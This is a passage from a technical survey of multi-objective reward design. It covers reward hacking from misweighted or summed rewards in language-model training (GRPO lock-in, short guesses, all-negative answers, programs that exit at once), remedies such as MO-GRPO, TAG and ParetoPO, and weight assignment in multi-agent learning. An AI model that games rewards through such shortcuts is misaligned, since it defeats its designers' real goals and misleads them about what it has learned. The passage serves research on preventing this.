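Two weighted sums of the same objectives can be hackable. Suppose the operator of the corridor robots would weight throughput at 0.25, but the designer used 0.5. Fast-Fast beats Fast-Slow 5 to 4 under the designer's weights but loses 2.5 to 4 under the operator's. Smaller errors do no harm while the robots have only the four joint policies, because every throughput weight between 0 and 4/11 ranks them in the same order. Such errors can do harm once the robots can share a coin with any bias. A coin that comes up Fast 72% of the time averages (7.2, 2.8). It scores 3.9 under a throughput weight of 0.25, just below Fast-Slow's 4, and 4.12 under a weight of 0.3, just above.

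Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, two rewards that each distinguish between some policies are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. For any reward on a finite set of policies, however, there is a different reward that distinguishes between some of the policies and never reverses the first reward's rankings, provided the vectors of how often each policy takes each action in each state do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes this condition in its corrected restatement of the theorem.

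Almost any error in the weights reverses some pair, so the definition cannot separate serious errors from trivial ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter test based on comparison with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. A result counts as reward hacking when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

### Early experiments with misjudged weights

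Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Four of the nine had the right objectives but the wrong weights, which they call misweighting. In their summary, they mark only one of these four as harmful, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too little. With that reward, the true reward dropped sharply once the agent's neural network passed a certain size. Penalising acceleration too little in traffic, or health costs too little in the epidemic, did not cause such a drop. In the Atari game, a larger network did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

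Their best-known example came from rewarding the wrong objective rather than from misweighting, so no choice of weights would have fixed it. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, and the larger networks learned to stop a car from merging onto a highway so that the traffic already there would not slow down. These experiments used small networks and hand-made flaws. They established that misweighting can cause reward hacking, but not that it usually does.

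Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the same benchmarks in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They attribute many cases of reward hacking to designers misjudging how small rewards, or rewards for several objectives, add up over a whole run. Their method keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to it from comparisons between pairs of runs.

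### From aliasing to lock-in

A fixed sum can fail even when every objective in it is sound. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for a correct final answer, for following the required format and for keeping to a length limit. They added the three rewards, each between 0 and 1, with equal weights, for a maximum of 3.

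Fixed weights can conceal trade-offs because different reward vectors can have the same weighted sum, a problem called profile aliasing. A correct answer that breaks the format and length rules has the vector (1,0,0), and a wrong, overlong answer in the right format has (0,1,0). Both score 1. In the corridor, equal weights give both Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow a score of 5. Different weights would alias different vectors, but no weighted sum of several objectives avoids aliasing altogether.

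The training algorithm sees only the sum. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, has the model write a group of answers to the same question. It then computes an advantage for each answer from its reward R:

A = (R − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of eight answers are correct but untidy, with rewards (1,0,0), and four are wrong but tidy, with rewards (0,1,1). The rewards sum to 1 for each correct answer and 2 for each wrong one, so the average sum is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of −1 and each wrong one an advantage of +1, so the update makes correct answers less likely.

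Tidiness is also much easier to learn than mathematics, so it accounts for most of the early gain. As tidy wrong answers become more common, fewer groups contain a correct answer that the model could learn from, so recovery is difficult. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in.

In their run with fixed equal weights, the average sum of the accuracy, format and length rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. If every answer had the same independent chance of being correct, the share of eight-answer groups with no correct answer would have grown from about 9% to 47%. Real questions differ in difficulty, which would make both shares higher.

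Unlike Fast-Slow, which no weights select, the correct and tidy answer (1,1,1) maximises the weighted sum here. It dominates the shortcut (0,1,1) and scores 3 against the shortcut's 2. The weighted sum therefore ranks the two correctly, but the learner gets stuck at the shortcut.

### The same results, ranked by dominance

Yuan and colleagues compared fixed weights with methods that adjust the weights during training. Two of these are versions of an earlier method, DRBO. One raises the weight of objectives that are improving, and the other raises the weight of objectives with low scores. Their own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to objectives that lag, fluctuate or stagnate. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100.

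| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, improving objectives | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| DRBO, low-scoring objectives | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points but raised the equal-weight average by 29 points. Both versions of DRBO dominate the fixed weights, so the model could have reached a result that was better on all three objectives.

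AMRP and fixed weights are incomparable because AMRP is 23 points more accurate but about 25 points worse on each of the other two objectives. It ranks below fixed weights on an equal-weight average. If the other two objectives share the remaining weight equally, AMRP overtakes fixed weights only when accuracy carries more than about 51% of the total weight, and overtakes the better version of DRBO only above about 73%. Someone who wants correct answers may well weight accuracy that heavily. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, which can reach the length limit before the model has completed the required format. Their claim that AMRP offers the best trade-off here still depends on how much one values accuracy relative to the other objectives.

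AMRP's advantage is clearer in their other experiments. They trained two models on answering questions with citations and two on open-ended requests, and AMRP dominated fixed weights in all four cases. On the citation task, it raised the correctness of Llama-3.1-8B from 37.42 to 65.72 and its citation quality from 81.00 to 85.39. The gains on open-ended requests were below one point, because helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly improve together, so there is little to rebalance.

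The damage also depends on the learning algorithm, so a designer cannot predict the outcome from the weights alone. With the same fixed weights, Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 37.53 under GRPO and 54.34 under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that evaluates answers with a separate value model instead of comparing them within a group.

### When the easier objective wins from any starting point

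In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple model that the easier objective can take over wherever training starts. The model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, each either 0 or 1. The learner chooses among three actions, one of which never earns anything. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and it also earns the primary reward with probability η, which they call the compatibility of the two rewards. The primary action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, which they call the primary success rate, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

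With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the probabilities are:

| Action | Both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither | Value vector (primary, auxiliary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | (0.10, 1.00) |
| Primary | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | (0.91, 0.10) |

The primary action scores 0.91 on the primary objective and 0.10 on the auxiliary objective, while the auxiliary action scores 0.10 and 1.00. The two value vectors are incomparable because each action is better on one objective. The auxiliary action has the higher unweighted sum, 1.10 to 1.01. Under a true reward that weights the primary objective at 0.9 and the auxiliary at 0.1, the primary action scores higher, 0.829 to 0.19. The auxiliary action's 0.09 advantage in the unweighted sum conceals a loss of 0.81 on the primary objective.

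That margin equals the chance that the primary action earns nothing, which is generally (1 − η)(1 − ρ). Their Theorem 1 covers every symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards interchangeably) that gives a higher reward for one success than for none, and at least as high a reward for two as for one. Under these rules, whenever η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's expected updates drive the probability of the auxiliary action to 1, even if the learner initially favours the primary action.

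The proof pairs the outcomes of the two actions, which earn the double reward equally often. Otherwise, the auxiliary action always has one success, while the primary action sometimes has none. Raising an answer's reward never lowers its advantage, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage in every possible group. As the learner samples the auxiliary action more often, it reinforces that action further.

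In one calculation, the learner initially chose the primary action with probability 0.45 and the auxiliary action with probability 0.05. At first the primary action became more likely, and the true reward rose with it. Then the auxiliary action came to dominate, and the true reward fell towards 0.19. A designer who stopped checking after the first phase would have missed the fall.

The theorem describes average updates in a model with one question and two rewards. The takeover can also be very slow. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the auxiliary action took about a million updates to reach 99% from one starting point, and many real training runs would end long before that.

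### Lower weights and hard questions

Giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight helps only on questions where ρ is large enough. In this model, the primary action has the higher weighted sum when the primary weight times ρ exceeds the auxiliary weight. With ρ = 0.9, any primary weight above about 0.53 is enough. But ρ is small on hard questions, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 favour the auxiliary action whenever ρ is below 1/9. A training set usually contains questions of many difficulties, so the same weights can favour different actions on different questions.

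GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and four of them are short. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the short answers score 0.1 and the long ones 0. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the short answers have an advantage of +1. With an auxiliary weight of 0.5, the advantage is also +1, so the size of the weight makes no difference in groups without a correct answer.

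Li, Woo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. They added one auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments) and another for negative final answers. The second was a deliberate loophole, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. They measured pass@4, the share of held-out problems a model solves at least once in four attempts.

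| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |

Under equal weights and the brevity reward, the 4B model's answers shrank to nine tokens, only enough for a guess. Its pass@4 of 0.220 was higher than the untrained model's but about a third of what training on correctness alone achieved. With the negative-answer reward, nearly every answer became negative. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the shift to negative answers in the larger model but not in the smaller one, and neither model avoided the collapse into guessing. The fact that weights work for one model is therefore weak evidence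 that they will work for another.

The last row is surprising because taking the lower of the two rewards gives no reward for brevity alone. The brevity results probably arise because this rule gives a long correct solution the same reward as a long wrong one, 0, while a short guess by the 4B model is right about one time in five. Guessing therefore earns more reward on average than careful work that exceeds the limit.

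The same pattern appeared in programming. When programs earned an extra reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the smaller model learned to write programs that exit immediately. Its pass@4 was 0.325 when trained on correctness alone and 0.000 when trained on the equal-weight sum of the two rewards.

### Equalising the influence of the objectives

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to differences in how much the rewards vary. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost entirely determines what the model learns. MO-GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward and divides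 by its standard deviation before adding them. Both correlations are then about 0.71, whatever units the designer uses.

MO-GRPO was tested on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When trained on the plain sum of the rewards, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, it reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, which dominates the untrained model. The two trained models are incomparable because each scores higher on one objective, but adding the scores would favour the model that had stopped writing Japanese. A separate language model judge rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for the plain sum.

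However, equal influence does not help when one objective is easier. In a group with one correct long answer and seven short wrong ones, MO-GRPO gives the correct answer +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for length, which total 0. Each wrong answer also totals 0, so the model learns nothing from its one success. In Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed much as the plain sum did. The 4B model's pass@4 was 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward. Their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantage is not a function of the summed reward. In their numerical calculations, MO-GRPO favoured the auxiliary action when compatibility was low, and above a threshold the outcome depended on the starting point.

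### Moving the weights during training

AMRP changes the weights during training. It multiplies three factors for each objective, then rescales the products so that the weights average 1. The first factor grows when the objective's average is below that of the others, the second when its scores fluctuate, and the third when it has stopped improving. At step 40 of the failed run, accuracy averaged 0.09 and the other two rewards about 0.94 each. With the default settings, the first factor alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the others about 0.2 each. A correct but untidy answer would then score about 2.6 and a tidy but wrong one about 0.4. Under equal weights, they scored 1 and 2 respectively.

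This helps only in groups that contain a correct answer. When all the answers are wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a small adaptive weight just as it cancels a small fixed one. AMRP also cannot distinguish an objective that lags because it is hard from one that lags because it deserves little weight, so it would increase the weight on both. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not check whether the rewards are valid, and they leave strongly conflicting objectives to future work.

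Simply choosing different fixed weights may provide part of the benefit. With the weight on accuracy fixed at twice each of the other two, Qwen3-4B averaged 45.92, 97.17 and 97.06. These averages dominate those from equal weights, although accuracy is still far below AMRP's.

### Paying for the auxiliary objective only after the primary one

Li, Woo and colleagues propose gating rewards instead of summing them. Their method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives a wrong answer a reward of 0, however short it is. With the setting they used, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short one gets 1. In the worked example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the average reward is now 0.505 for the primary action and 0.10 for the auxiliary action. They prove that GRPO's expected updates then converge to the primary action from any starting point, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

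If every answer in a group is wrong, all rewards are 0 and brevity has no effect. If one answer is correct, it gets the highest reward. TAG is a non-linear function applied to each answer before averaging, so it falls under the ESR criterion.

Compared with training on correctness alone, TAG with the brevity reward shortened the 4B model's answers by 44% but lowered its pass@4 by about five percentage points, to 0.581. With the negative-answer reward, the model's pass@4 was 0.632, almost the same as with correctness alone.

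A gate needs one objective that deserves priority. To find it, the method first trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps. It then picks the reward whose copy has changed least from the original model, on the assumption that exploitable rewards pull a model towards unusual behaviour. This picked correctness in every setting, but the method's inventors caution that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. The method also does not handle several primary objectives, so it offers little help to an operator who regards both throughput and safety as essential.

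### Ranking answers by dominance

The remaining remedy uses the partial order directly. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train language models that can call tools such as a Python interpreter, with one reward for correct answers and one for few tool calls. Their method, ParetoPO, begins with weights that change according to how much the model has extended its set of undominated results. It then sorts each group of attempts into ranks. Undominated attempts have rank 1, attempts that only rank 1 dominates have rank 2, and so on. An attempt's advantage is

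A = (number of ranks − rank + 1) + β(s − 0.5)

Here s is the attempt's weighted sum, rescaled from 0 to 1 within its rank, and β is at most 1, so an attempt in a worse rank can never have a higher advantage than one in a better rank.

With equal weights and β = 0.5, the formula gives one run of Fast-Fast or Slow-Slow a credit of 2.25, one run of Fast-Slow 1.75 and one run of Slow-Fast 1. Fast-Slow gets more credit than Slow-Fast, which it dominates, but the weights still place it below the two extremes, so ranking by dominance reduces the role of the weights without removing it.

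On the MATH500 benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO reached 80.0% accuracy with 0.9 tool calls per problem. The same model reached 77.8% with 2.1 calls when trained for accuracy alone, and 71.2% with 2.0 calls when trained with MO-GRPO, so ParetoPO dominates both. Replacing ParetoPO's ranking with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered accuracy to 77.0%. The user's weights had a larger effect. A weight of 0.2 on accuracy gave 71.5%, and a weight of 0.8 gave 78.7% with more tool calls than the best setting of 0.6.

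These tests did not include an auxiliary reward as easy to exploit as the brevity reward. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the short ones dominate the long ones, so ranking by dominance would also push the model towards short guesses. Li, Woo and colleagues also tested a Pareto-dominance method they had adapted from image generation, and it collapsed with both auxiliary rewards. With many objectives, dominance would put most attempts in the same rank, so the weights would again determine almost everything.

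### Whether the learner only followed the weights

One might object that the learner only followed the designer's weights. A designer who adds correctness and brevity with equal weights treats a short wrong answer as being as good as a long correct one, and the learner acts accordingly. The objection fits Li, Woo and colleagues' theorem, where the auxiliary action has the higher sum. If the designer did value the two rewards equally, the outcome would be right and there would be no reward hacking. The same reasoning applies to Yuan and colleagues' comparison of AMRP with fixed weights, since equal weights favour the fixed-weight result.

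But some of the measured results were poor even under the designer's own weights. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, both versions of DRBO reached a higher equal-weight average than training directly on that average. In Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments, the 1.7B model trained with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers ended with a correctness reward of at most 0.03 and almost only negative answers. Its weighted sum was therefore at most about 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.127. Training on correctness alone reached 0.31 with about 4% negative answers, which scores about 0.283 under the same weights. By following the advantages that GRPO computed within each group, the learner ended with less than half the weighted sum it could have reached. Better weights help only when the sum misstates what the designer wants. If the learner gets stuck below the maximum, the training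 method needs to change too.

### When an objective is itself flawed

Keeping the objectives separate does not help if one of them measures the wrong thing. A model that gives only negative answers gets the highest possible score on the negative-answer reward, so another model can dominate it only if it matches that score. Li, Woo and colleagues make the general point that Pareto optimality on the measured rewards is not sufficient, because the true reward may differ from all of them.

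Dominance can even discard the good options when a higher recorded safety score no longer means more safety. Suppose the corridor's safety sensor fails and reports a 10 when both robots drive Fast. Fast-Fast then has a recorded vector of (10,10), which dominates the other three joint policies, so the recorded Pareto set contains only the most dangerous one.

Separate scores still make some flaws easier to notice. A sum of about 1.03 reveals little, but a correctness score of 0.03 beside a negative-answer rate of 1.00 shows that the model has learned to give negative answers rather than correct ones. This check would miss the faulty sensor, since both of its recorded scores look excellent. A gate is similarly limited because it only protects the primary objective from a flawed auxiliary one. If the primary measure is flawed, the gate directs all the training towards it.

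### From single models to groups of learners

All the language-model experiments above train one model at a time. Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations come closer to training a group because they train several cars, but one policy controls all of them. No one seems to have measured aliasing or lock-in directly in teams of separate learners yet.

The closest evidence concerns other kinds of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues cite a game of hide-and-seek with three to six agents, in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly because the designers had set no penalty for leaving the play area. That reward left out an objective entirely. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) finds that language models which learned to exploit automated tests can pass the behaviour to other models through code and shared memory, even when the recipients are stronger.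 It studies how the behaviour spreads once one agent has it and does not involve fixed weights.

Aliasing works the same way in a team reward as in a single model's. Lock-in could well be more severe in a team, because a better joint policy may require several agents to change at once. With a throughput weight of 0.55, Fast-Fast scores 5.5 in the corridor and Slow-Slow scores 4.5. If both robots start out Slow, the weighted sum falls to 4 if only A switches to Fast, and to 3.45 if only B does. If each robot independently tries Fast on 10% of runs, both try it together on only 1%. Most of their experience would therefore favour staying Slow, even though Fast-Fast has the highest sum under their shared weights.

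## One weighting for the whole team or a different one for each agent

If the corridor robots get stuck at Slow-Slow under a shared throughput weight of 0.55, the operator can train each robot with a throughput weight of 0.7 and still judge the result at 0.55. At 0.7, Fast scores higher for each robot whatever the other does, so both end up driving Fast, which is also the best result at 0.55. It can therefore be useful to train agents with different weights from those used to judge the team.

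### Two cars and two robots

Agents may also need different weights from one another. At the junction without signals, where two cars with the same priorities may collide or both wait, Wang and colleagues propose that one car put more weight on passing efficiently and the other on yielding. Even if all the passengers want the same mix of speed and safety, the cars have different roles in providing it.

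The corridor works the same way. In each row below, each robot has one speed that scores higher under its own weights whatever the other robot does, so the result is easy to predict. (Often an agent's best action depends on what the others do, and one then has to ask which joint policies are stable.)

| A's throughput weight | B's throughput weight | Result | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Fast-Fast | (10,0) |
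| 0.3 | 0.3 | Slow-Slow | (0,10) |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Fast-Slow | (4,4) |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Slow-Fast | (3,4) |

The weights in the third row lead to Fast-Slow, which no shared weights select. The weights in the fourth row have the same average and differ by the same amount between the robots, but they lead to the only dominated joint policy in the corridor. Agents with different weights can therefore end up at a dominated joint policy, which never happens when the team maximises one weighted sum with positive weights.

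### When different weights help the team

Wang and colleagues try to learn a good assignment of weights with a method called Preference Coordinated Multi-agent Policy Optimization (PCMA). All agents receive the same team reward, a single number such as 1 for winning a game. Each agent i also receives its own vector of guiding rewards, one per objective, and has its own weight vector pᵢ. The list of these weight vectors is the preference profile. Agent i learns to maximise

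Uᵢ = J_team + pᵢ · Jᵢ

Here J_team is the expected return from the team reward, Jᵢ is the vector of expected returns from the guiding rewards, and the dot is a weighted sum. The guiding rewards matter because a team that rarely wins learns little from a reward for winning. Only J_team measures success, so the method searches for a profile under which agents produce a high J_team when each pursues its own Uᵢ.

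Their main theorem concerns one small learning step. Let gᵢ be the gradient of J_team with respect to agent i's policy, meaning the direction of change that raises the team's return fastest. Agent i's contribution on objective k, written bᵢₖ, is the inner product of gᵢ with the gradient of the agent's own return on that objective. It is positive if a small change that improves the objective also helps the team. If every agent takes a step of size η up the gradient of its Uᵢ, the team's return changes by approximately

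ΔJ_team ≈ η Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + η Σ pᵢ · bᵢ

The second term depends on the weights, but the first does not. A case with two agents and two objectives shows how. Let the contribution vectors be b₁ = (1,0) and b₂ = (0,1), so the first agent helps the team only through its first objective and the second agent only through its second.

| Profile | p₁ | p₂ | Σ pᵢ · bᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | (1,0) | (0,1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
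| Uniform | (½,½) | (½,½) | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Swapped | (0,1) | (1,0) | 0 + 0 = 0 |

To isolate the effect of diversity, the theorem splits this sum into a part from the averages across agents (p̄ and b̄) and a part from the deviations:

Σ pᵢ · bᵢ = N p̄ · b̄ + Σ (pᵢ − p̄) · (bᵢ − b̄)

N is the number of agents. The first part is 1 in all three profiles. The second part is 1 for the matched profile, 0 for the uniform profile and −1 for the swapped profile. The matched and swapped profiles are equally diverse, so diversity alone cannot explain the gain.

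The theorem rules out the swapped profile by assumption. It requires a constant κ > 0 such that, for every agent whose weights differ from the average,

(pᵢ − p̄) · (bᵢ − b̄) ≥ κ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

The assumption requires an agent that puts more weight than average on an objective to also contribute more than average through it. The deviation part is then at least κ times the sum of the squared deviations. The matched profile satisfies this with κ = 1, but the swapped profile does not satisfy it for any positive κ. The result depends mostly on this assumption, which already requires the agents' differences to be helpful.

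Different weights are not always best either. The sum is linear in each pᵢ, so it is highest when every agent puts all its weight on its own largest contribution. If both contribution vectors were (1,0), giving both agents the weights (1,0) would produce the highest sum, 2, while giving one agent (1,0) and the other (0,1) would produce only 1.

Wang and colleagues also work out in full a small game in which two agents each choose a position on a line, with some random noise. The team reward is highest when the first agent is one unit above the second and their midpoint is 0. One guiding objective draws both agents towards +1, and the other draws both towards −1. The best shared weights are equal, and with them the agents settle at ¼ and −¼ for a team return of −1.5625. If the first agent uses weights of (¾, ¼) and the second uses (¼, ¾), they reach the best positions, ½ and −½, for a return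 of −1.5. If they swap these weights, agents that start learning at 0 stay there, with a return of −1.75.

However, agents that learned from the team reward alone would also reach ½ and −½ in this game. Equal guiding weights pull both agents towards the middle, and different weights cancel that distortion. The game therefore shows that different weights can beat shared ones when agents use guiding rewards, but not that the team needs guiding rewards. The reason to use them is that in some problems the team reward is too rare or too noisy to learn from.

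### How PCMA learns the weights

In PCMA, each agent has a planner that maps the agent's observation to a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. At every step, the planner draws a weight vector from this distribution, and the agent chooses an action based on its observation and the weights. During training, critics that take every agent's observation as input estimate the team's return and each agent's return on each objective. After training, each agent acts using only its own observations.

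An agent's policy learns from the team's advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected, plus a constant λ₂ times the agent's own weighted advantage. The planner learns from the team's advantage plus a diversity bonus, whose size depends on a second constant, λ₁. The bonus stays the same when agents swap weights, so the planners can learn which agent should take which weights only from the team's advantage. In a task with two agents and two landmarks, a λ₁ of 0.1 or 0.2 improved early learning compared with no bonus, but 0.5 slowed it. A λ₂ of 0.5 made learning unstable.

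Wang and colleagues tested PCMA on eight cooperative tasks, with three runs of each, against the standard algorithms MADDPG, IPPO and MAPPO. The baselines weighted the guiding objectives equally.

| Task | Measure | Best baseline | PCMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Spread (cover two landmarks) | Success rate | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Safe Predator-Prey | Success rate | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Catch (drones intercept a target) | Success rate | 0.87 | 0.94 |
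| Escort (drones surround a moving target) | Average reward | 33.72 | 34.27 |
| MOMAwalker (walkers carry a package) | Distance | 75.04 | 93.64 |
| StarCraft combat, map 3m | Success rate | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft combat, map 2s3z | Success rate | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft combat, map 8m | Success rate | 0.80 | 0.87 |

PCMA matched or beat the best baseline on every task, but its margin exceeded the standard deviations across runs only in Cooperative Spread. That task suits the method unusually well. Its two objectives are closeness to the first landmark and closeness to the second, and the team succeeds when the agents cover one each. The agents learned to favour different landmarks. A team can divide these objectives among its members, but one car at a junction cannot handle safety for another, because a collision involves both.

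The baselines used equal weights, so the comparison does not show whether a better shared weighting would have done as well. Wang and colleagues partly address this with an additional test on Cooperative Spread, in which they replaced the learned weights with random ones and, separately, with the average of the agents' weights. They conclude that the benefit comes from coordination rather than random diversity.

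### The crossing in simulation

The evidence for PCMA is weakest at the road junction, the example that motivates it. The test used the CARLA driving simulator, with up to ten vehicles at a time at a four-way crossing without signals. Each vehicle followed a fixed route and learned only its speed, with no built-in right of way. This version of PCMA extended Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, and did not use the Dirichlet planner. Vehicles from the north and east started with weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and those from the south and west had the reverse. A learned adjustment then shifted these weights during training.

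| Setting | Method | Completed (%) | Collided (%) | Completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | SAC | 68.6 | 31.4 | 1,692 |
| Cooperative | PCMA with SAC | 69.6 | 30.4 | 1,716 |
| Competitive | SAC | 67.9 | 32.1 | 1,674 |
| Competitive | PCMA with SAC | 68.0 | 23.3 | 1,192 |

In the cooperative setting, PCMA's averages dominate SAC's, but by margins smaller than the variation across the three runs. In the competitive setting, an extra term encouraged the two groups' weights to stay at least 0.25 apart. The collision rate fell by about nine percentage points, but completed trips per hour fell by 29%, so neither result dominates the other. About 9% of PCMA's vehicles neither finished nor collided, which suggests that some of the added safety came from waiting.

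### Working out what each agent contributed

PCMA already gives each agent its own guiding rewards. When every agent receives the same reward vector, as in the corridor, an agent cannot tell from the vector whether its own action helped. An agent that contributes nothing can still earn a high reward because its teammates do well, which is known as the lazy agent problem. In a large team, one agent's effect on the total is also small compared with the noise from everyone else.

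Difference rewards were an early remedy. An agent's difference reward is the team's actual score minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G is the team's score, z describes the state and all the agents' actions, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i absent or taking a default action. Yliniemi and Tumer, in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, extended difference rewards to several objectives. They computed the difference separately for each objective, then combined the results by a method fixed in advance, either a weighted sum or a product.

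In their first test, 100 agents each chose one of seven bars. Each bar was best with five customers, so the bars could not suit everyone. Seventy agents were of one type and thirty of the other, and a second objective rewarded an even mix in each bar. Over 30 runs, agents that learned from an equally weighted sum of difference rewards came close to their final performance after 1,500 of the 15,000 episodes. Every solution found with the team's reward, or with a reward based only on an agent's own bar, was dominated by one found with difference rewards.

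Yliniemi and Tumer then made 20 of the agents selfish. Teams that had learned from the team's reward did badly, while teams that had learned from the weighted difference rewards lost 98.4% less of their hypervolume, the area of objective space that a set of undominated results covers. In a second problem, 50 robots move one load and try to save effort. The team's effort score counts all 50 robots, but a robot's difference reward for effort depends only on whether that robot pushed.

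Mannion, Devlin and colleagues prove in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* that difference rewards preserve dominance between an agent's actions. When the other agents' behaviour is fixed, a difference reward subtracts the same vector from each of the agent's options, so it cannot change how they compare. In the corridor, with Slow as the default action and B driving Slow, A's options of (4,4) and (0,10) become (4,−6) and (0,0), which are still incomparable.

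This does not extend to changes that involve several agents. Fast-Slow dominates Slow-Fast, which is the only dominance relation in the corridor. A's difference rewards for the two are (4,−6) and (0,0), and B's are (0,0) and (3,−6). Neither robot's rewards show the dominance, because both robots would have to change speed to move from one joint policy to the other.

Mannion and colleagues compare difference rewards with potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the environment moves from state s to state s′. Φ is the designer's rating of how promising each state is. Shaping requires prior knowledge of which states are good, and a poor rating can lead the agents to a worse joint policy. Difference rewards require an estimate of how the team would have done without a given agent. In two test problems, one of them a simulation of electricity generators, agents using these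 methods found Pareto-optimal solutions.

In *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in NSGA-II Using Difference Evaluations*, Yliniemi and Tumer add difference rewards to NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that ranks candidates by dominance. The rewards either bring large benefits or destroy the team's performance, depending on where in the algorithm they are added.

### Learning individual weights from the team's weights

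Xia and Herrmann's method, MIRL, combines a similar measure of credit with learned weights. All agents receive the same reward vector, and the user specifies the team weights, which alone determine how good a joint policy is. Each agent also has individual weights that guide it.

A learned critic estimates the team's return on each objective for any combination of actions. MIRL calculates an agent's credit by taking the estimate for what the agents actually did and subtracting the average estimate over the actions this agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose the robots have driven Fast-Slow and each currently picks Fast half the time. With B fixed at Slow, the average over A's actions is (2,7), halfway between (4,4) for Fast and (0,10) for Slow. A's credit for driving Fast is therefore (4,4) − (2,7) = (2,−3). By the same calculation, B's credit for driving Slow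 is (4,4) − (7,2) = (−3,2).

With equal weights, both credits are −0.5, so training makes A less likely to drive Fast and B less likely to drive Slow. With a throughput weight of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, both credits are +0.5, so training reinforces Fast-Slow.

MIRL learns the individual weights in a cycle of four steps:

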